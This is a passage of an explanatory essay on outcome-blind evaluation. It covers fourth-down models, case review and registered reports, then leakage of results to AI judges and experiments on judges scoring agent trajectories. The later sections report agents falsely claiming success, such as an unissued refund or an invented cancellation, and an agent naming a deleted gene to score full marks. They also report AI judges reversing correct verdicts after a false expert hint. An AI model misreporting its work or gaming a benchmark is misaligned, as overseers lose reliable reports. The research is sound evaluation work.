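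They were confident about 48 percent of the recommendations for all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022 and uncertain about 27 percent. The best option's estimated advantage was under one percentage point on 44 percent of plays. My invented coach's advantage of 1.9 points could easily fall within the margin of error too.

Brill and colleagues conclude that analysts shouldn't criticise a coach for ignoring an uncertain recommendation. On plays where the researchers were confident of the right choice, coaches made it 91 percent of the time when it was to kick, but only 49 percent of the time when it was to go for it. Romer's main finding therefore still holds, although analysts can fairly use a model to judge only about half of the individual decisions.

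Even these figures probably understate the uncertainty. Bootstrapping shows how much a model's advice depends on which games were in the data, but it can't account for what the model leaves out. Public data round the distance to whole yards, although a few inches can matter on fourth down. They also don't include the play the coach had in mind. The Philadelphia Eagles, for example, have a short-yardage play that works much more often than the league average.

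### Results still enter in bulk

An expected-value model scores a decision without using its result, but building the model requires the results of many other decisions. Bajons and Kook used 4,308 goals to estimate the value of a shot. Lichess based its formula on games between players rated about 2300, and Stockfish's developers calibrate its scores using games the engine plays against itself. A one-pawn advantage in Stockfish's scoring now means a 50 percent chance of beating an equally strong opponent.

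Luck matters much less in thousands of results than in one. But analysts can exclude a game's result completely only by leaving that game out when they build the model. Brill and colleagues judged plays from 2018 to 2022 with a model built on games from 2006 to 2021, so the model's data included many of the games they judged. Each game's influence was probably tiny because the data covered 4,101 games, but one case could have a substantial influence in a field with only 20 past cases.

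A large sample doesn't remove systematic errors. If good finishers take more than their share of shots, an expected-goals model will overestimate what an average player would score. Bajons and Kook reduce this problem by also estimating how likely each player was to take a given shot.

Analysts also need results to check whether a model is good. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (2026) compares two models of American football on four games. ESPN's model scored better on average on two standard measures of accuracy, while an open-source model scored better on a third measure, based on betting. Four games are far too few to settle which model is better.

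### Where the method works

To estimate expected value, a model needs either known rules, which let it work out what could happen next, or many comparable past cases. Chess has both, and its rules let an engine explore the consequences of moves nobody has played. A model of fourth downs in American football depends mainly on what happened to earlier teams.

The model also needs a nearly complete description of the situation at the time of the decision. A chess position fits on a single line of text, but a football coach may know that a player is limping, which the model's data may omit. Analysts can also give the model information that arrived after the decision. *From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026), a review of basketball research, therefore recommends checking that every input was available at the time. It also warns against treating a good result as proof that a recommendation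 improved the decision.

Finally, the model has to be better at the decision in question than the people it judges. Otherwise a disagreement may be the model's mistake. Stockfish easily meets this condition, but a fourth-down model may meet it only when its advice is clear.

Medicine has many comparable cases for common decisions, such as whether to offer a bypass operation, but its records are incomplete. Suppose surgeons avoid operating on patients who look frail, and nobody records frailty. The patients who had surgery will do better partly because they were already stronger, and a model will overestimate the benefit of operating. Randomised trials avoid this problem, but they may not include patients like the one under review. A model would also have to weigh survival against pain and disability, and patients differ in how much each matters to them, whereas a chess engine only has to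 consider winning, drawing and losing.

Research has no equivalent of a win in chess or sport. A well-designed study that finds no benefit from naps has succeeded, but a model that counted positive findings as wins would treat it as a failure. Publication bias would also make a model built on published studies too optimistic about new ones. Original projects, almost by definition, have the fewest comparable cases on which to base an estimate.

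Major policy decisions are harder still to judge this way. A government may reform its pension system once in a generation, and people change their behaviour in response, so earlier reforms in other countries are only loosely comparable. With so few cases, it would be hard to show that a model was better than the officials it judged. The method is more promising for decisions that officials make thousands of times, such as which restaurants to inspect, provided they record what they knew when they chose.

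## How does the hidden result leak back to the judge?

Outcome leakage happens when a judge learns something about a result that was meant to be hidden from them. A referee may have heard the findings at a conference, and a medical reviewer may work out the outcome from a stray line in the file or from which cases were chosen. An AI judge may remember the result from its training, find it with a search engine or pick up a hint from its instructions. Even when the judge doesn't know the result, an author who knew it may have written the work to fit it.

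### When the author already knows

Results-blind review can't stop researchers who have already finished a study from fitting the introduction to findings they know. Referees may also come across the findings in a preprint, a version of the paper that its authors have posted online. The guest editors of *Comparative Political Studies* therefore asked researchers who submitted finished studies to document that they had not posted or circulated their results anywhere a referee could find them, Findley told Retraction Watch.

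A registered report avoids the problem if the data don't exist yet, but many researchers want to use data that do. PCI Registered Reports accepts their plans and grades them by how much the authors could already know. Suppose that the psychologists studying naps decide to use a national survey that asks people about their naps and tests their memory. Their level would depend on what they could truthfully say:

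| Level | What the psychologists can say |
|---|---|
| 6 | The survey hasn't taken place yet. |
| 5 | The data exist, and we can prove that we haven't had access to them. |
| 4 | We could have downloaded the data, but we certify that we haven't. |
| 3 | We have the file, but we certify that we haven't looked at any of the data. |
| 2 | We have seen how often people nap, but not their memory scores. |
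| 1 | We have seen both, but we haven't compared nappers with other people. |
| 0 | We know whether nappers remember more. |

PCI Registered Reports rejects plans at Level 0. At Levels 1 and 2, it usually requires precautions such as a stricter statistical threshold, an analyst who doesn't know which group is which, or a report of what many reasonable analyses would have found. It generally waives these precautions for reviews of published research. If a project combines several sets of data, the lowest level applies to the whole article.

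Levels 1 to 4 depend on the authors' honesty, but the level appears beside the finished paper's abstract, so readers can take it into account, and many journals set their own minimum. Dujols and colleagues, who tested a questionnaire about physical closeness on 183 French students, got Level 3 because they already had some of the data but certified that they hadn't looked at any of it. A journal that requires Level 4 wouldn't automatically accept their paper.

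Researchers who start collecting data before their plan is approved normally drop to Level 3 or below. However, PCI Registered Reports let Guérin and colleagues keep Level 6 for a study of musical rhythm, although they had started collecting data late in Stage 1 review. Nobody had changed the design after that point, so the data couldn't have influenced it.

### Clues in the record

In the case of the trainee who mistook a blood clot for pneumonia, someone might remove the scan and the final diagnosis from the file but leave in a line about a transfer to intensive care. The reviewer would then know that the patient got worse. An entry that the trainee wrote the next day might also reveal this, because "Patient looked well on leaving and was told to return if breathless" sounds like it was written by a doctor who expects questions. Gaps can be just as revealing, for example if someone has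 blacked out passages only in the files of patients who died. Removing everything after the moment of the decision from every file is safer.

In a Norwegian study of breech births, *Adherence to guidelines and suboptimal practice in term breech delivery*, two outside obstetricians judged the care without knowing which babies had died. They read a detailed summary of each delivery and saw copies of the baby's heart tracings, but nothing about the baby's condition after birth. The study's first author wrote the summaries and seems to have known the outcomes, so the wording could have hinted at the outcome.

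The heart tracings may also have been a clue, since a death is more likely after an alarming one. But the doctors at the birth had the same tracings, and nobody could judge their decisions fairly without them. Some clues to the result are also part of the evidence for the decision, so a reviewer with a complete record can always guess a little about the result.

### Clues in the choice of cases

If a hospital reviews only deaths, editing the files can't hide the outcome. The remedy is to include patients who survived. Launay and colleagues began with an enquiry into children who had died of severe bacterial infections, then added the children who had survived them in the same region's paediatric intensive care unit over the same years. The survivors had been seriously ill too, so reviewers couldn't identify the deaths just by looking for the sickest children.

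Reviewers can easily guess a hidden outcome when most of the files share it. *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care* describes a review of deaths that included a small number of survivors to put the findings in context. Including them is useful for comparison but does little to hide the outcome. If 300 files were of patients who died and 20 were of survivors, a reviewer who assumed that everyone died would be right 94 percent of the time. With equal numbers, the same assumption would be right half the time.

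Researchers who test whether AI models can predict events face a similar problem. Waiting for future events takes months or years, so they often ask about past events and try to restrict the model to what people knew beforehand. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an answer already known in 2025 must be no. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set had been settled early in this way, and at least 10 percent in another were trivial for a similar reason.

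Questions that researchers write from old news stories also leak the answer, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would think to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. A hospital can similarly choose cases by something that came before the outcome, such as the date of admission.

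### When an AI judge remembers the result

A language model is trained on text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If someone asks it to judge a central bank's decision from 2021, it may have learned from that text that inflation rose in 2022. Most research on this problem concerns models that make forecasts rather than judge decisions, but the same knowledge is available for both tasks.

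Telling a model to ignore what happened later only partly works. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on nine models, using 477 questions from a forecasting website. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The models did much better on questions settled before their training cutoffs than on questions settled afterwards. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48 percent of that gap.

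The models' written reasoning showed little sign of this. Among models trained to reason at length, 98.8 percent of the written reasoning did not mention later events, yet these models had a larger remaining gap than the others. So checking a judge's reasoning for mentions of the result is not enough.

Memory may not explain all of the remaining gap, though. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models only questions settled after their training cutoffs, so the models couldn't have remembered any answers. Four of the five still did clearly better on the questions that were settled earlier. Models know more about the world just before their cutoff, which legitimately helps them predict what happens soon afterwards.

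Li and colleagues made a stricter comparison by testing two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training stopped in September, scored 0.204. The two were about equally good on later questions, so the late-2024 questions weren't simply easier. But DeepSeek had also read months more of ordinary news leading up to the events, so the 52 percent figure probably overstates how much the models remembered.

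Even a vague memory of the outcome can make a model's forecast much more accurate. Suppose that a model would give an event a 40 percent chance without that memory, and the event happened. The squared error is 0.6², or 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 percent, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.3², or 0.09. Zhang and Stadie show that moving a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the right answer removes *w*(2 − *w*) of the error.

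Models' memories do seem to be vague. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports a test of recall for 100 past events, in which a model identified the new number-one song on the US chart but was unsure of the date. Stated training cutoffs can also be unreliable. GPT-4o normally responded that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. The safest rule is to use a model only for decisions whose results became known after its release.

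People who run these experiments can leak results too. In *Frontier Autolab* (2026), firms made up of AI agents replay fifty years of technological history, and their scores rise in the later eras. The firms may have learned from experience, or the models may remember more about recent technology. One decision specified a warning sign that closely matched GPT-3, a model released five months later, but the human operator had written that decision and also knew what was coming.

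### Search results from the future

A model that doesn't remember a result may still be able to look it up. To prevent this, researchers often limit searches to pages from before a certain date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well this works on about 390 forecasting questions. At least one page revealed the answer for 41 percent of questions with Google's date filter and 55 percent with DuckDuckGo's.

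Some pages had changed since they first appeared. A missile database from 2017, for example, listed launches up to 2023. One old article had an up-to-date list of related stories beside it, and another page showed a false date for its last update. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had happened by then.

El Lahib and colleagues then gave a model 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page containing the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.242 with only the leak-free pages, hardly better than always predicting 50 percent, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most.

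Even if every later page were removed, the result could still leak through the way today's search engine ranks the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" in pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

Extra filtering helps, but small leaks add up. In *OracleProto* (2026), 1.37 percent of a sample of 10,000 search results still revealed later facts after filtering. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives a similar estimate of 1.65 percent for another system. If an AI judge reads 50 results and each has a 1.37 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

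1 − 0.9863⁵⁰ ≈ 0.50

Leaks probably cluster around certain questions, so the true figure is likely lower. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a copy of the web saved before the result was known.

### Clues in the instructions

The people who write an AI judge's instructions can also reveal information the judge shouldn't have. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, studied whether AI models see intentions in short animations of moving triangles, as people do. Three AI judges scored the models' descriptions, and the researchers compared the scores with published human averages. An audit then found that the judges' instructions included an expected score range for each clip, based on those same averages. For some clips, the judges were told to expect a score of 4 to 5, and the human average was 4.3.

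The researchers removed the ranges and had the judges score the same descriptions again. For the clips that mattered most, the average fell from 2.46 to 2.31 on a five-point scale. The models still scored well below people, so the conclusions didn't change. But if the models had scored close to the human average, nobody could have known how much of the similarity came from the instructions.

An earlier score can have a much larger effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports an experiment in which eight AI judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the instructions said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points,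 while Llama 3.1 8B's scores barely changed.

The attempt number and the score appeared together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But either could reveal an outcome. For example, an AI judge that reads "attempt 3" can infer that the first two attempts failed.

Warning the judge to disregard an earlier label or score helped in one test but not in another. When GPT-4.1 sorted messages into categories, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76 to 68 percent, but with the warning, the label made no difference on average. When it scored a summary, the warning didn't reduce the effect of an earlier score, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it. Leaving out the earlier score is simpler and more reliable than warning the judge about it.

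Letting the judge check the facts itself may not be enough either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 rows of a database. It scored the work 0.99 without a hint, but 0.70 after reading a false note attributed to an expert who had supposedly screened the work.

### Asking judges to guess

To find out whether a result has leaked, organisers can ask judges to guess it after they have recorded their ratings. The questionnaire in the Norwegian breech study also asked the two obstetricians for a prediction about each delivery. Clinical trials often ask patients or assessors to guess who received which treatment, then summarise the answers with a blinding index. Bang's index is calculated separately for each group:

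(correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

A "don't know" answer counts only in the denominator. The index is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, about 0 if people guess at random and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. The older James index gives one figure for the whole trial, which is 0 if everyone guesses correctly, about 0.5 if people guess at random and 1 if everyone says they don't know.

Suppose reviewers read the files of 50 harmed patients and guess "harmed" for 30, "unharmed" for 10 and "don't know" for 10. Bang's index for this group is 0.4. If they give the same mixture of answers for 50 unharmed patients, the index for that group is −0.4. The 0.4 is then explained by the reviewers' expectation of harm rather than by a leak, because they couldn't tell the two groups apart.

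A good judge should beat chance at guessing outcomes even without a leak, because unsound care harms patients more often than sound care does. Among 100 harmed and 100 unharmed patients from the invented hospital, about 33 of the harmed and 18 of the unharmed received unsound care. A reviewer who spots every unsound decision, and guesses "harmed" only in those cases, will be correct for 33 harmed patients and 82 unharmed ones, or 58 percent. A reviewer who also notices which patients were most ill will do better.

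So the guesses need a better comparison than chance. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave language models only a date and asked whether the US economy had grown by more than 2 percent a year in that quarter. They measured how often a model rated a quarter of strong growth above a weaker one. Random guessing would do this half the time, but a model trained only on text from before 2012 scored 60 percent for the years 2012 to 2024, although it couldn't have read about any of them. The researchers therefore compared ordinary models with others that couldn't know the answers, and six of the seven ordinary models did clearly better than their main comparison.

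It also helps to ask judges what gave the result away. The instructions in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) ask a model that recognises an event to supply details, such as a final score, that it could know only from memory. A hospital could ask its reviewers the same kind of question. An answer such as "the transfer to intensive care on page 9" is much better evidence of a leak than a correct guess, and it shows the organisers what to remove.

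### Swapping the result

A judge may know the result without letting it affect the rating. To test whether a clue affects ratings, organisers can do what Caplan and colleagues did with the anaesthesia cases, but change only that clue. One copy of a patient's file might mention a transfer to intensive care, while another says that the patient went home. If reviewers rate the care equally in both copies, the clue does not bias their ratings, however well they can guess the outcome.

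*Lessons from Luck* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that write themselves lessons from past tasks. In 256 simulated settings, an agent had used either the more reliable or the less reliable of two tools, and the researchers assigned a success or a failure. They tested whether the lesson written from that chance result changed which tool a fresh session of the same model chose.

Swaps are especially easy with an AI judge, because it can rate each copy in a separate session with no record of the other. Organisers can't easily swap a result that the model memorised in training, but they can change the names and dates so that the model is less likely to recognise the case. If a disguised version of the central bank's decision gets a better rating than the original, memorisation is a likely reason, but the disguise may also have removed something relevant, such as the state of the economy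 at the time.

Finding no difference is reassuring only if the test was large enough. If reviewers' ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the test needs about 63 independent ratings of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

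## What changes when the final result is hidden from an AI judge?

When researchers told an AI judge whether an agent's work had passed a simple test, the judge's scores predicted much better whether the work was really good, but mostly because the judge repeated the test result. When the result was hidden, the scores were less accurate on their own but added almost as much information beyond the test result. Hiding the result therefore seems to lose little if the judge still sees the task, the rules and the agent's steps. Most of the judges in these experiments were small or mid-sized models, far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

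### A check that neither the agent nor the judge saw

To test whether an AI judge is right about an agent's work, researchers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the judge. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan and colleagues created one for agents that write software tests. Each agent had to write a test that would fail because of a known bug and pass once the bug was fixed. The agent could run its test on the faulty software but never saw the fix.

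A test may fail on faulty software for a reason unrelated to the fault, so the researchers ran the tests again with the real fix in place. A test succeeded only if it passed twice on the repaired software and still failed after an unrelated change to the faulty version. Of the 1,255 trajectories, 722 produced a test that ran and failed on the faulty software, but only 208 of those tests passed this hidden check.

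AI judges read the trajectories and gave ratings from 1 to 5 for five aspects of the work, such as how specific the test was to the bug. Nobody asked them to predict the result of the hidden check. The researchers used the average of the five ratings, which was more accurate than the same judge's overall score.

They measured accuracy with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the judge gave a higher score to a random trajectory from the 208 that passed the hidden check than to a random one from the 1,047 that didn't, counting a tie as half. Random scores have an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ones have 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a harsh judge and a lenient one have the same AUC if they rank the work the same way.

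### Telling the judge the verdict

The largest of the main judges was Qwen3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It scored the same trajectories under four conditions:

| What the judge saw | AUC | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The trajectory only | 0.728 | |
| The trajectory and the real fix | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
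| The trajectory without the tools' outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |
| The trajectory and the visible verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |

Only the visible verdict made a clear difference. It showed whether the agent's test had run and correctly failed on the faulty software. The judge never learned the result of the hidden check.

The verdict is a strong clue because a test that doesn't run, or doesn't fail on the faulty software, can't pass the hidden check. Imagine a judge that ignores the work and gives one score to the 722 tests that ran and failed, and a lower score to the other 533 trajectories. All 208 successes are in the first group, along with 514 failures, so its AUC would be

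(533 + 0.5 × 514) / 1,047 ≈ 0.75

That is better than the 0.728 that the real judge achieved by reading the trajectories.

We can test whether the verdict also gave the judge more insight into the work by measuring how much the judge's score adds to a prediction that already uses the verdict. A statistical model that predicted the result of the hidden check from the verdict and the resources the attempt used, such as how much text the agent produced, had an AUC of 0.826. Adding the blind judge's score raised the AUC by 0.050, and adding the informed judge's score raised it by 0.056. The informed judge's lead therefore shrank from 0.103 to 0.006 once the verdict was taken into account.

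A team that wants a single number to predict success might still prefer the informed judge. But if it reports both the visible verdict and the informed judge's score, it will count the same fact twice and may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

This experiment doesn't prove that the judge had outcome bias. A test that doesn't run is worse work, so a lower score may be fair. The verdict also wasn't completely hidden in the first condition, because the trajectory showed what happened whenever the agent tried out its test. The judge made much better use of this information when someone stated it in words.

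### What the blind score added

Four smaller judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added only 0.014 to 0.023 to the statistical model's AUC, and none of these gains was clearly above zero. Letting the 14-billion-parameter model reason before it scored the work raised its own AUC from 0.665 to 0.700, but its gain over the statistical model still wasn't clearly above zero. Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from another family, added 0.049, so the gain wasn't limited to Qwen3.

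The largest judge's score was most useful for the 722 tests that ran and failed, because they all have the same verdict. Among those with above-median scores, 42 percent passed the hidden check, compared with 17 percent of the rest.

The researchers also gave the statistical model eight simple counts and measurements, such as how many files the agent had read and how often it had run its test. The judge's contribution then fell from 0.050 to 0.020, and Yan and colleagues conclude that simple counting recovers most of what the judge adds. Their own figures make this doubtful:

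| What the model predicts from | AUC without the judge's score | AUC with it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| Verdict, cost and eight counts | 0.827 | 0.847 |

Adding the counts raised the AUC by only 0.001. If they contained most of the judge's information, they should have helped nearly as much as adding the judge did. The judge's contribution shrank because the full model did worse than the one without the counts, perhaps because it had too many inputs for only 208 successes. Counting takes little effort and may be worth doing, but this experiment doesn't show that it can replace a judge.

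The gain from the blind score may not hold for other work either. Of the successes, 91 percent came from two of the seven software projects. The judge also added 0.110 for trajectories from the smallest agent, but only 0.020 and 0.012 for those from two larger agents, whose visible verdicts and costs were already more informative.

### A judge that sees only the ending

Some companies do the reverse and show an AI judge only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested what such a judge misses at a simulated customer support desk. A scripted agent handled each case correctly. Mohammadi then made copies with one fault each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged.

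A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply couldn't have detected any of these faults, because they changed neither. It still flagged between 34 and 76 percent of them, depending on the kind. For example, the judge wrongly flagged 13 of the 17 full-price refunds among the correct runs. If the agent skips the eligibility check in those 17 cases, the judge will read the same replies and flag the same 13, so it will seem to have caught 76 percent of the faults.

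Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination, the share of faulty copies that a judge flags minus the share of correct originals that it flags:

13/17 − 13/17 = 0

A perfect judge would score 1, and the same model did so on these four kinds of fault when it saw every step and had instructions to check each one. It flagged all 200 faulty copies and none of the 100 correct runs. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same view and instructions caught 99 percent of the faults, but it was useless as a judge because it flagged 397 of the 400 trajectories.

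The judge had to see the steps to detect these faults, whatever its instructions. The larger model's paired discrimination on them was about zero when it saw only the reply, even with instructions to check each step. It was 0.69 when the model saw every step, even with instructions to judge only the reply.

Seeing the steps didn't make the judge check the reply, though. In some copies, the agent ended with an invented assurance, for example that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The step-checking judge scored only 0.18 on these copies. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 attempts.

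Real faults may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Mohammadi let a model handle 60 cases by itself, and an automatic checker found problems in 13 of them. The step-checking judge flagged only six of the 13.

This judge could see the outcome, because the steps included the refund itself. The experiment shows that a judge needs to see the steps, but not what happens when the result is removed from them.

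### Judging one step at a time

In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), AI judges rated each step of an agent's work knowing only what the agent had known at that point. They didn't see later steps or their own verdicts on earlier ones. A medical reviewer is in much the same position when reading a patient's file with everything after the decision removed.

Three data scientists then checked the errors the judges had reported in 225 trajectories from customer service and data analysis tasks. They agreed with the location of 75 percent of the 1,131 reported errors, but with both the location and the explanation of only 49 percent. The best judge scored about 88 percent for location and 65 percent for explanation. Judges did better with more reasoning. One model reported errors in the right place 59 percent of the time with little reasoning and 84 percent with a lot.

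However, the data scientists saw the whole trajectory, so they may have had hindsight bias themselves. They may have accepted a weak criticism because the task later went wrong, or rejected a reasonable one because the agent later fixed the problem. A fairer comparison would have used people with the same limited view as the judges. The data scientists also reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged as errors, so their checks can't show how many errors the judges missed.

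### When the verdict is false

In the software-testing experiment, the verdict was always true, so the judge had good reason to use it. *Grounded but Not Immune* tests what happens when the verdict is false, using AI judges that could check the agent's work themselves by running code or searching a database. Each judge assessed a trajectory three times without a hint, then three more times after reading that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, this one-sentence hint overturned up to 40 percent of initially correct verdicts.

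The two strongest judges were Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 75 percent of Opus's harmful reversals and 67 percent of Sonnet's, the judge investigated properly, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert. The two judges also gave in more often after longer investigations. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10 percent of correct verdicts.

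Warning the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the harmful reversals from 18 to 5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the warning also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the judge corrected after reading the hint, from 30 to 12 percent. The hint always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so it was true whenever that verdict was wrong.

The researchers conclude that judges should learn to test such hints against the evidence, and that hiding them would be a mistake. That makes sense if the judge is deciding whether the agent succeeded, since an earlier reviewer may have noticed something. But a judge rating the agent's decisions doesn't need anyone's opinion of the result, so leaving the hint out is simpler.

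### How to redact a trajectory

Redacting a trajectory is harder than cutting off its ending, because the same line can be both the result of one step and the reason for the next. Suppose an agent edits a program, runs a test and sees it fail. Deleting the failure hides the result of the edit, but it also makes the agent's next step look arbitrary.

The procedure in *Counsel* solves this problem. The judge rates the edit using a record that stops before the test runs, then rates the next step using a record that includes the failure. The drawback is that a 30-step trajectory needs 30 separate judgments.

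For each step, the organisers could prepare the record like this:

| Part of the record | Keep or remove | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The task, the rules and any source documents | Keep | The judge can't recognise a broken rule without knowing the rule. |
| Earlier steps and what the tools returned | Keep | The agent based its decision on them. |
| The step itself, with the agent's reasoning | Keep | This is what the judge is rating. |
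| Everything that happened afterwards | Remove | It shows how the decision turned out. |
| Final test results, rewards and customer ratings | Remove | They state the result directly. |
| The agent's closing message | Remove, then check separately | It tells the judge that the agent succeeded, whether or not this is true. |
| Reviewers' notes, earlier scores and attempt numbers | Remove | They can sway the judge or reveal earlier failures. |
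| Model names, costs and revealing file names | Remove | They can identify the agent or hint at the result. |

An agent's claim of success counts as a result because the judge may believe it. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that 616 of 1,730 failed customer service trajectories ended with a false claim, such as that a refund had gone through. Confident language of this kind raised AI judges' scores for task completion by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the agent had completed the task.

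Deleting the closing message isn't enough to make a judge reliable. Advani tried this, and also tried deleting everything the agent had written. Across five judges and several sets of instructions, no combination achieved an AUC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. A simple program that learned from word patterns did much better, scoring 0.93 when it read only the closing message and 0.92 when it read everything else. Signs of a false success therefore appear throughout the trajectory, which is another reason to stop the record at each decision.

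The closing message still matters, because a customer may act on it. After the first judge has rated the steps, a second judge could compare the message with the full record. Mohammadi's judge rarely caught invented promises when it checked everything at once, but the experiment didn't include a separate check.

File names and other hidden labels are easy to overlook. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) describe an agent that learned how they had altered its data from a file name stored inside a compressed file. They therefore rewrote every file in the same way, including the ones they hadn't altered.

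*K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scientific tasks, shows that careful redaction is practical on a large scale. Its organisers replaced folder names with codes, removed the names of models and companies, and withheld the price per unit of text, which can reveal who made the model. This hid which model had done the work, but not how the work turned out. The judges still received a list of every tool call, error and recovery, and could open the files the agent had produced. The 4,806 judgments cost $997, or about 21 cents each.

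### When missing information makes the work worse

Redaction can also remove information the judge needs. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant replied that the passages it had found didn't include the cost. The judge saw nothing wrong with this answer until it read the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot.

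An uninformed judge does more harm when an AI system acts on its feedback. Kumar and colleagues took 1,080 responses to instructions that contained checkable requirements, such as a length or a keyword. The models that had written the responses revised them once, and a program counted how many requirements they met:

| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Original responses, before any revision | 84% |
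| From a judge that saw only the response | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| From a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| A correct list of the requirements that had failed | 90% |

The models could still see the original instructions, but the uninformed judge's complaints led them to break 331 requirements and fix only 90. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of requirements met fell from 85 percent to 73, then 71, then 68. Feedback also did harm when the judge saw the user's general request but not the specific requirements, as might happen if a company keeps its rules in a separate document.

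Results on other tasks were less clear. In question answering, feedback from a judge without the source material lowered accuracy from 77 to 73 percent, but telling the model to revise without any feedback lowered it almost as much, to 74 percent. In arithmetic, the instruction alone was far more harmful than the uninformed judge's feedback. It lowered accuracy from 88 to 69 percent, probably because the model had no new information and changed answers that were already right.

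The researchers had recorded their predictions in advance, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set. One of those 32 was that uninformed feedback would cause harm, and they found this harm again when they repeated the experiment with a different judge.

These judges lacked the task's requirements or source material, which an outcome-blind judge should always have. The most useful feedback in the table was a correct list of what had failed, which supports revealing the result. An agent needs to know the result to repair its work, but a judge can rate the agent's earlier decisions without it.

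The effect of showing the judges a reference answer varied by task. When they assessed news summaries, also seeing a correct summary by someone else removed most of the benefit of seeing the original article, perhaps because two good summaries can look quite different. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. In the software-testing experiment, seeing the real fix made no clear difference.

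An AI judge may not need all of the source material. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the most relevant 11 percent of a source, it found 98 percent as many errors as with the full text, but raised slightly more false alarms.

### Do stronger judges need the same protection?

Most of this evidence comes from models much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Larger models may be better at reading a trajectory without the result, as the 32-billion-parameter judge was, but knowing the result may influence them just as much. Telling the 14-billion-parameter judge the verdict, with reasoning switched on, raised its AUC by 0.071, while the larger judge's rose by 0.103. A false expert verdict swayed the two Claude models about as easily as the weaker judges in the same experiment.

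An answer key can mislead a judge in a similar way. Zhang and Li gave AI agents questions about biological data, then altered or removed the evidence for the right answer. One agent had to name the gene that identifies a certain type of cell, but the researchers had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing, named it anyway as "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

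AI judges that read the agents' analyses could also reward answers that ignored the altered evidence. The judges had the original answer key, so an answer that matched it could seem well reasoned even when the agent had remembered or guessed it. A supervisor may similarly overlook a trainee's mistake if the patient recovers. But the experiment can't show whether the judges would have done better without the key, because they always had it.

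Nobody seems to have tested a leading model of late 2026 as a judge of the same trajectories with and without the final result. Yan and colleagues have released all 1,255 of their trajectories. Scoring them under all four conditions would cost a little over $1,000 at the *K-Bench* cost of 21 cents per judgment.

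## Can AI judges score plans and reasoning before any result exists?

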